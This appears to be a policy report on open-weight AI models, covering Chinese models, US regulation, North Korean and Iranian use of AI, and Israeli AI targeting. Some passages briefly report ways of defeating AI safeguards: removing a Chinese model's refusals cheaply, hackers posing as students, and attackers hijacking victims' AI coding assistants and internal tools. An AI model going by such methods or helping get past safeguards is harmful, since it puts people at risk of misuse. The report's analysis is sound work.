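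BIS has excluded from the exemption files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, so those files remain subject to the export regulations even when people post them online. It could presumably treat the weights of dangerous models the same way. Developers would probably challenge this in court as a restriction on speech, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Their case would be weaker than one about source code, because weights are billions of numbers that no person can read.

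Such a rule would also do little about China, because it would apply to Amazon and Meta but not to Moonshot, whose release of a model from Beijing is not an American export. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, most obviously chips.

### Policy on American open models

The federal government has considered restricting American open models and has so far decided against it each time. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, to study the issue. In July 2024, the NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew.

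The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open weights. Its main argument was that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States should make sure that the leading ones were American. The plan proposed easier access to compute for start-ups and academics, and called for CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models.

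That was still the official position in late 2026, although open models had become good at hacking since the NTIA reported. The NTIA had wanted the government to watch for this kind of evidence. The government has responded with a voluntary review of powerful new models in general. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June lets officials examine such models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch.

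A review before release matters more for an open model than a closed one, because the developer can't fix an open model afterwards. Outsiders can't tell whether the administration's review takes this into account. The administration finished its seven-page framework for the review on 31 July but has refused to release it in a freedom-of-information case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

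### The dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July made the argument over Chinese models public. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that Entity List designations and sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that used covert distillation to steal intellectual property, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

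Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List seems unlikely to cut off American access to models that anyone can download, although Axios's source thought a listing would effectively block unlicensed access to the laboratory's models. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a file sends it almost nothing. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face's staff could still use its GLM-5.2 in July 2026. A listing would put more pressure on American hosting companies that work directly with the Chinese developer.

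A real ban would need a different legal power. The Commerce Department might be able to use its authority over information technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

In a joint letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights lower costs, prevent customers from getting locked in to one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August.

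The letter never mentions China. It makes a good case for American open models, which hardly anyone in the administration was proposing to ban, but readers have to apply the argument to Chinese models themselves. In a more direct request, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the administration not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, according to a POLITICO report relayed by AskFuzz. Start-ups among them said that cheap Chinese models could replace costly credits from American providers.

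Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two leading closed-model companies were making similar recommendations on federal regulation. OpenAI, which has published weights of its own, signed the industry letter within days. Anthropic did not sign, and faced accusations that it wanted to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

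In a statement of 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years to make and distribute.

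The accusation of self-interest has some basis, since tighter chip controls and less distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. But Amodei's argument against a ban, discussed below, is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

In August, some senators criticised the administration's June order to Anthropic as part of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" that gave customers more reason to choose open-weight models from China (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

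### What the House committees found

On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give the details.

| Company | Chinese models it used | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
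| DoorDash | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in computing costs for each family |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model, as the base for Composer 2 | The main model in its coding product, Cursor |

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. The committees accept that running the models in the United States, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The committees do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law, at least in the first part of the report.

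The evidence shows wide use more clearly than dependence. The threshold for counting model families was so low that DoorDash's 25 might have cost only $125,000 altogether. The company estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. It could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. That figure presumably includes downloads worldwide, so it is weak evidence about American companies.

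Anysphere is the more worrying case because its customers didn't know which model they were using. The public learned of Composer 2's origin only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model underneath. A defence contractor could also be using a Chinese model without knowing it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 bars contractors from using DeepSeek's models in their work for the Pentagon, but a contractor can comply only if it knows which models its software contains.

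The investigation also found better evidence of Chinese military interest than the ChatBIT paper. In July, a tender for a PLA cyber training facility required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees point out that major American companies use some of the same model families, though Airbnb's copy of Qwen has no connection to the PLA's.

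The twelve recommendations would restrict some uses of Chinese models but not ban them generally. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the restrictions would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver. The committees also propose a standard for tracing a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a national effort to build open American models. They want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. A Forbes report, which the committees cite but do not confirm, puts those sales at about $500 million a year.

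### Banning Chinese models

The chairmen's comparison with Huawei and ZTE is the best argument for acting early. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the two Chinese companies threatened American telephone networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Chinese models could be harder to remove because people can copy, modify and rename them. Some Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements from large commercial users, so prices may rise once customers have adapted their systems.

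The committees also make a security argument, citing independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that uses such a model to write software could introduce flaws without noticing, even if the model's developer never intended them.

Amodei objects that a ban would bind only legitimate American businesses, while criminals and foreign armies would keep using the models. The most dangerous Chinese model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the military. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

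The comparison with Huawei is also weaker than it looks, because replacing a radio mast means sending a crew, whereas DoorDash could change most of its models almost at once. Users could also keep running copies they had already downloaded if prices rose or China banned exports. These are strong objections to a general ban but much weaker ones to a narrow ban. A power grid operator or a defence ministry has good reason to avoid software that nobody can fully inspect, and it can afford an American alternative.

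### Labelling and testing

Labels would fix the problem that the Anysphere case exposed with fairly little burden, since only buyers who care about a model's origin would need to ask about it. Testing goes further because it measures what a model can do. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities, and not only by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can write working exploits is a problem for an American hospital even if an American model writes better ones.

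But a test result applies only to the version tested. The House committees report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Testers can account for this by removing the safeguards first, which would show realistically what criminals could do with the model. Testing wouldn't stop those criminals, though, because a Chinese developer can publish a model before any American agency has seen it. Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would be effective only if it were global and China agreed to it.

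Hidden behaviour is harder to address because current tests can't rule it out, and labels depend on honest suppliers. Testing and labelling would therefore work best in government purchasing, where a supplier who lies about a model's origin risks losing the contract and being prosecuted. They would help buyers choose models but can't limit what rivals or criminals download.

### Competing with American open models

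American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and good. The most direct way to change this is to offer better models. The House committees found that the top American open model placed tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

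Less than two weeks after the committees reported, Amazon's Ergo came close to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model. One release can therefore change the ranking, but staying near the top requires someone to keep paying for new models and giving them away. Companies with leading closed models have little commercial reason to do so, and persuading them with subsidies would be expensive.

The more serious objection is about security, because China, Iran and North Korea could also download an American open model. A model that only matches Kimi K3.1 Pro would give them little they lack, while giving American companies a domestic alternative. A model well ahead of every Chinese release would give them part of the lead that the chip controls exist to protect. A sensible subsidy would therefore aim to match the best Chinese open models on price and quality, and leave the most advanced American models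 closed.

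## How North Korea and Iran use AI under sanctions

Neither North Korea nor Iran has published a model close to the leading Chinese or American ones, and neither can legally buy the chips to train one. North Korea wants AI mainly for money and military technology, while Iran wants it for regional influence, control over its own population and, since February 2026, survival in a war with the United States and Israel. Most public evidence about both comes from American companies, which can monitor their own servers but see much less of what happens elsewhere.

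### North Korea's policy, research and hardware

In March 2025, North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and said that unmanned weapons and AI should come first in modernising the armed forces. Outsiders can't tell from state footage how much such a drone does by itself. The government had already set up an AI research institute in 2013, and the country's leading universities teach AI.

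UN sanctions, as well as American export controls, bar North Korea from buying AI chips. In 2017, the UN Security Council banned sales of machinery and electronics to the country, so selling it a Chinese AI chip is as illegal as selling it an American one. Enforcement has weakened since 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Sanctions do much less to stop North Koreans from using foreign AI services. Many of the country's hackers and remote workers operate from China or Russia, where they have ordinary internet connections and can open accounts under false names.

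### AI in North Korean hacking

Early use was modest. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), written with OpenAI, described a North Korean group using language models to gather information about experts on the country and draft phishing messages. The two companies had found no significant attack that used the models they monitored.

By October 2026, North Korean hacking groups were using AI routinely. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) rated the most active groups on a four-stage scale. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), none was still at the lowest stage, and three had reached the highest, where groups use AI throughout their workflow.

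| Group, in Microsoft's naming | What Microsoft observed in 2026 | Role or sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Sleet | Hackers posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week | Speed and breadth of the approaches |
| Onyx Sleet | More than 100 decoy documents, used against South Koreans | File records show dozens created within minutes |
| Coral Sleet | A repeatable way to plant malicious code in private software projects | Probably built with an AI development platform |
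| Jasper Sleet | Fake job applicants | AI wrote résumés and interview answers and kept invented identities consistent |

Ordinary template software can also produce dozens of personalised documents in minutes, so Microsoft's confidence about Onyx Sleet must rest partly on what the documents contained. Google had more direct evidence about the same group, which it calls APT45. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google judged that the group could hardly have managed such a large collection of attacks without AI.

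So AI mostly increases the volume of operations. Microsoft found that people still directed them, but this may be changing. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described experiments with AI agents, though reliability problems and operational risk still limited them. Seven months later, Microsoft saw Onyx Sleet and another North Korean group, Pearl Sleet, using Artex, the Chinese agent program from the South Korean bank breaches.

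Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says hackers use Artex to speed up existing work such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) says the program can get from a first scan to lasting, privileged access within minutes, but uses no new techniques. Free attack software like this is as hard to recall as published model weights. Artex's developer removed the code from GitHub in October, but other people had already copied it, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

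### The remote IT workers

Thousands of North Koreans hold remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send much of their pay to the state. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that the scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year. Many use "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employers' computers running so that the workers appear to log in from there.

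North Korean job fraud uses AI at nearly every stage. The FBI warned in January 2025 that applicants had used face-swapping software in video interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Nisos, an American security company, infiltrated a cell that used AI in its interviews. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the fraud has also spread to those two fields. Better AI-written English might explain some of that expansion, since these jobs depend less on programming, but employers' growing suspicion of remote programmers might also explain it.

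In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some North Korean workers with jobs at large American companies seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea had previously needed years to train people for these jobs. If Anthropic's interpretation is correct, AI gave the state a much larger pool of employable workers.

But this gain didn't depend on Claude in particular. Models far behind the frontier, including some that run on a good desktop computer, can easily write cover letters and routine code. Microsoft has suspended 3,000 email accounts that North Korean workers created. Such measures slow the workers down and reveal some of them to employers, but they can open new accounts or switch to a downloaded model.

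### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within three days, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Jade Sleet (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Other companies froze perhaps $3 billion of the stolen funds. The rest is more than five times the highest estimate of what the IT worker scheme earns in a year, though North Korea probably keeps only part of it after paying launderers.

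*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) recounts Binance's own investigation of the hack. In June, an employee trying to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the company's wallets. They approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and in September the engineer downloaded a test assignment that contained malicious code. In October, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach more engineers' computers.

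People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Changpeng Zhao, who founded Binance, said after the theft that AI was "making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks the speed of the attack and the laundering suggests North Korea was at least using AI to improve its methods. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says of the other steps that "none of it required a model" and argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element.

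The speed of the laundering is weak evidence that AI was used. The launderers moved funds through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions, switching to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but ordinary scripts can do that. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought people had probably overseen an automated process, and doubted that an AI agent had run it. North Koreans may not have done the laundering themselves. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly sells stolen funds to Chinese launderers, who take over the risk.

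The group's approach also predates modern chatbots. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, North Korean hackers stole roughly $600 million from the Ronin network, reportedly after sending an engineer a fake job offer. Chainalysis, another tracing company, reports that the average loss in a North Korean crypto attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. If the 2026 figure includes the Binance theft, that theft alone could account for the whole rise, so the increase isn't necessarily a sign of better tools.

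Segal is therefore probably right that the hackers could have done most of this without a model, but AI may well have let them research and contact more engineers until one responded. In June, the month the Binance intrusion began, Microsoft saw the same group approaching targets through fake recruiters at unusual speed. Zhao and Segal also both have an interest in how the attack is explained, since blaming AI draws attention away from Binance's permissions and Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity on video calls.

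Google has found a suspected North Korean group abusing victims' AI coding assistants at several cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Neither chip controls nor limits on published weights would stop this, because hackers who take over a victim's AI tool use the victim's model and compute.

### Iran's national AI programme

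Iran has a more ambitious civilian AI programme than North Korea and a larger scientific community. In 2021, its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for Iran to become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2024 and, in March 2025, presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Officials said the platform would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

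Iran's hardware falls far short of its AI ambitions. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a speed of about 0.56 petaflops. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can in theory do the same high-precision arithmetic nearly as fast. Iran has probably smuggled in better chips since then, but there's no sign that it has the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model.

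Open weights have already helped Iranian researchers work around this shortage. In early 2024, a team from the University of Tehran published PersianMind, which it built by adding Persian vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and training the model further in Persian. This took a tiny fraction of the compute Meta had used to train Llama 2. PersianMind is better evidence of Iranians benefiting from published weights than anything in the threat reports, and it was open academic work on a language that American companies had served badly.

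### Phishing and influence operations

Iran's hackers have mostly used AI to make deception more convincing. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes APT42, a government-backed group that specialises in winning targets' trust. The group used AI models to research a believable reason for making contact and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, to look up official email addresses. By September, Google was reporting that Iranian hackers also used language models to develop attack infrastructure and create fake personas, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

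OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had banned accounts it linked to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had earlier attacked water systems. The group had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave the group only small advantages, which it could have got from public tools without AI. That judgement was about 2024 models and probably understates what the group could get from models of late 2026.

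Influence operations have gained even less from AI. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian campaign that produced articles and social media comments about the American election, most of which attracted few or no reactions. In May 2026, Google said that influence actors from Iran, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political satire and other material, but had not gained breakthrough capabilities from it. This is unsurprising, because Iran never had much trouble writing propaganda, and making text easier to produce doesn't help it find foreigners who will read and believe it.

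### Surveillance and internet shutdowns

At home, the Iranian state uses AI mainly to identify people. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had used drones and facial recognition to enforce the compulsory headscarf, including at the entrance to a university in Tehran. Some of the equipment comes from abroad. In December 2022, the United States put the Chinese camera maker Tiandy on the Entity List, partly for helping the Revolutionary Guards obtain American components.

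Large language models matter little for surveillance by facial recognition. Facial recognition needs far less compute, and good software for it was available well before ChatGPT. It also needs cameras and a database of citizens' photographs, and the Iranian state has both. Open-weight language models could help a security service monitor what people write, because it could run a downloaded model on intercepted messages and sort far more of them than its officers can read. There is no public proof that Iran does this.

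Iran's internet shutdowns give its government another reason to want models that run domestically. The government restricted nearly all international connections during the June 2025 war with Israel and again during the January 2026 protests. In a shutdown, ordinary Iranians lose access to foreign models hosted abroad, as do any officials who rely on the same connections. A model running inside Iran would still work, and the government could decide who used it.

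### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel used AI to help select targets in this war. Iran's most important weapons, ballistic missiles and long-range drones, can fly to fixed coordinates without AI. There is very little public evidence that AI improved Iran's own military operations, though much of what happened inside its armed forces remains secret.

Iran's clearest effect on AI was physical damage to data centres. In early March, during Iran's retaliation against Gulf states, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. These sites provided general cloud computing to banks and other businesses, and Amazon's report does not establish whether Iran chose them because of AI. Still, a country far behind in AI had interrupted a rival's computing services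 with inexpensive drones. Closed models share this weakness because their users depend on data centres that an enemy can hit, whereas copies of published weights are scattered across the world.

Iran did not obviously need advanced AI for cyberattacks either. In March, Handala, a hacking group that security companies link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility for an attack that disrupted the American medical equipment company Stryker. The attackers reportedly misused the company's own device-management software, which requires administrator access but not a powerful AI model.

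AI-generated videos spread widely, but their origin is often unclear. During the June 2025 war, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. Supporters and people seeking advertising revenue can make such videos as easily as a government can, so view counts are weak evidence of what the Iranian state achieved.

### American services, Chinese services or open weights

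Some ways of accessing AI are much more likely to be discovered than others, so the published record is an unreliable guide to which ones North Korea and Iran use most. It suggests that both rely mainly on American services.

| Route | Public evidence of use by the two states | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | Extensive, for both | The provider |
| Chinese hosted model | Very little | The provider and perhaps Beijing |
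| Published weights on a rented server | Very little | The hosting company, if it looks |
| Published weights on the state's own machines | Kimsuky's tools; Iranian academic models | Almost nobody |

Some hackers still want the strongest closed models. Google found them using automated sign-ups and intermediaries to get anonymous access to premium versions, which they probably wouldn't do if free downloadable models worked as well. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes others posing as students in hacking competitions to get past safeguards.

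Chinese AI services would be an obvious choice for North Koreans living in China. But Chinese developers don't regularly publish threat reports like those of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so even if many North Koreans used these services, the public would see very little evidence of it.

The best evidence of open-weight model use concerns Kimsuky, the North Korean spying group. According to KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, Genians found Ollama and GPT4All, programs made mainly for running downloaded models, on infrastructure it linked to the group. It also found software that lets a model search a collection of documents before answering. This combination would suit a spy agency that wants to search stolen files by asking a model about them.

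That makes local use of published weights more likely than the report of "local" tools alone did, but it doesn't show which models Kimsuky ran or what it achieved with them. Reuters could not independently verify the findings. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* adds that the group used local tools to evade monitoring. Evasion is a plausible motive, but so are cost and a poor internet connection.

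### What threat reports miss

Suppose a state runs 100 projects on American services and another 100 on downloaded models. If the American providers detect 30 of the first group and investigators find two of the second, American services will account for about 94% of publicly known cases but only half of all projects. These numbers are invented, but projects on American services are almost certainly detected more often than those on downloaded models.

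Security companies can partly correct for this by investigating break-ins. Google's May report drew on such investigations as well as on Gemini accounts, and its November edition also covered tools from other companies. In one criminal case, Google concluded that AI had helped to write an attack program because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, though it didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini. Such traces can show that a model was involved, wherever it ran, but they rarely identify which one, and a careful programmer can delete them.

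Some uses of AI, such as summarising stolen blueprints or sorting intercepted messages on a downloaded model, leave nothing for a victim to find. Threat reports therefore probably give too much weight to phishing and fraud, and underestimate AI's use in intelligence analysis and domestic repression the most.

The same bias makes trends hard to interpret. If American companies tighten their checks and report less North Korean misuse next year, the drop could mean that the checks worked or that the hackers moved to downloaded models. Google has acknowledged that no direct measure can stop hostile groups from developing their own AI tools. A fall in reported misuse should reassure governments only if investigators also find less AI-assisted activity on victims' networks.

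### What open weights would change

Published weights mainly give North Korea models it can use privately and keep permanently. Two servers running the largest Chinese model would be enough for Kimsuky's analysts but not for thousands of remote workers, who could use smaller models on their own computers.

Iran would gain most from having models that keep working during a shutdown or a blockade. PersianMind suggests that it has enough engineers to adapt them to Persian and to government work. But local servers are easier to bomb than foreign ones, and better equipment would be harder to replace.

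Even with a model's weights, North Korea and Iran would have to find most of the other things they need themselves. Stolen cryptocurrency would still have to be laundered by other means. A model might help a weapons engineer understand a foreign paper, but the engineer would still need materials and test flights. The shortage of chips would also continue to limit large automated hacking campaigns.

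## Israel's military use of AI, the war on Iran and Israeli regulation

Israel has few of the shortages that limit Iran and North Korea. It can buy American chips and cloud services, and it has enough engineers to build its own military software. Its recent wars are therefore a useful test of the argument that armies want open weights because no foreign supplier can switch them off. The evidence so far only partly supports that argument. Israel's best-known targeting systems don't appear to rely on open weights, and when Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, the unit turned to another cloud company.

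### From data to a strike

Armies that use AI for targeting mostly use it to find candidates for attack. Software searches phone records, images and other intelligence for people or buildings that resemble known targets. Officers then decide whether each candidate is a lawful target and how to attack it. An early mistake carries through to the strike unless somebody catches it.

| Stage | What happens | How error or haste can enter |
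|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Agencies collect calls, locations and images | Records go out of date and phones change hands |
| Nomination | Software or an analyst proposes a target | The software learned from bad examples, or commanders lowered its threshold |
| Human review | An officer accepts or rejects the proposal | The officer trusts the software too much or has only seconds |
| Planning | Staff locate the target, estimate civilian deaths and choose a weapon | The estimate rests on old population figures |
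| Strike | Aircraft or missiles attack | The target has left since the last check |

The risk at the review stage is automation bias, which Human Rights Watch (2024) describes as excessive trust in a digital tool's output that can persist even when other evidence contradicts it. Human Rights Watch also examined some planning data that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake, and found that the population figures for Gaza matched a census from ten years earlier. It could not confirm what the military used the data for.

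### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people. Most of what is publicly known about both comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

*'A mass assassination factory'*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, includes descriptions of the Gospel by seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The military has confirmed the system's basic purpose, saying that it "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that a machine of this kind produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year.

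In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with between 103 and 122 a day in the 2014 war. Software accounts for at most part of the increase, because commanders also widened the range of things they would bomb. Half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. The army had been attacking such targets since at least 2014 and didn't need AI to find the high-rises.

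+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender gave almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the software examples of known militants and a large unlabelled population, and it looks for people who resemble the examples. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses, though many civilians in a bombed city also change both.

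At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and judged 90% of them to be linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. If the sample's 10% error rate applied to all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The true error rate was probably higher. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training examples included civil defence workers. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted such people as correctly identified.

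The same officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

The rules for using Lavender's list also mattered more than its accuracy, because they could have led to thousands of civilian deaths even if the list had contained no errors. Two of the officers said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night and with unguided bombs.

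It is unclear how many strikes depended on Lavender, because the officers disagree about the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved reliance on Lavender only about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names entered the tracking programs some weeks later.

### The military's denial

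The Israeli military rejects most of this. In the statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must independently examine every target.

The Israeli military's claim that Lavender is only a database is hard to believe. In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The military may be relying on a very narrow reading, in which the software only ranks people and an analyst does the identifying.

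The claim about independent review is harder to assess. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The testimony of six people with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous and nobody outside the military can check their story against its records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, also notes this lack of access, though it concludes that Israel has used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

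### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Systems like Lavender need an enormous amount of surveillance data, and the Israeli military kept some of it on an American company's servers. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit storing data from the mass surveillance of civilians, and hired a law firm to investigate.

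Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled a set of services, including cloud storage and AI, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of a Dutch data centre by then. Extracts from The Guardian's reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre indicate that it did so within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

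According to The Decoder, Microsoft's investigation confirmed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, but Microsoft acted without examining what the military had stored. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy may therefore learn of a breach of its terms only when journalists find it.

The Israeli military has also used commercial AI models. The New Arab cites a February 2025 Associated Press investigation, which found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. Much of this use was for transcription and translation, and a mistranslated phone call can introduce false information into the first stage of the targeting process.

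### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026 and divided the targets by region and type. The Times of Israel's *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike* reports that Israel struck missile launch sites in western Iran while American forces attacked launch sites and naval targets in the south. Minab is in the south, and an Israeli military spokesperson knew of no Israeli strike near it, so the strike there is evidence about American targeting. Much less is public about how Israel used AI in Iran.

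American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to combine intelligence from many sources and help officers select targets. The system included Anthropic's Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports that The Decoder summarises. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared some of the targets in peacetime.

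That day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and American officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported similar findings from its own sources.

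Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went astray among systems that did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder describes.
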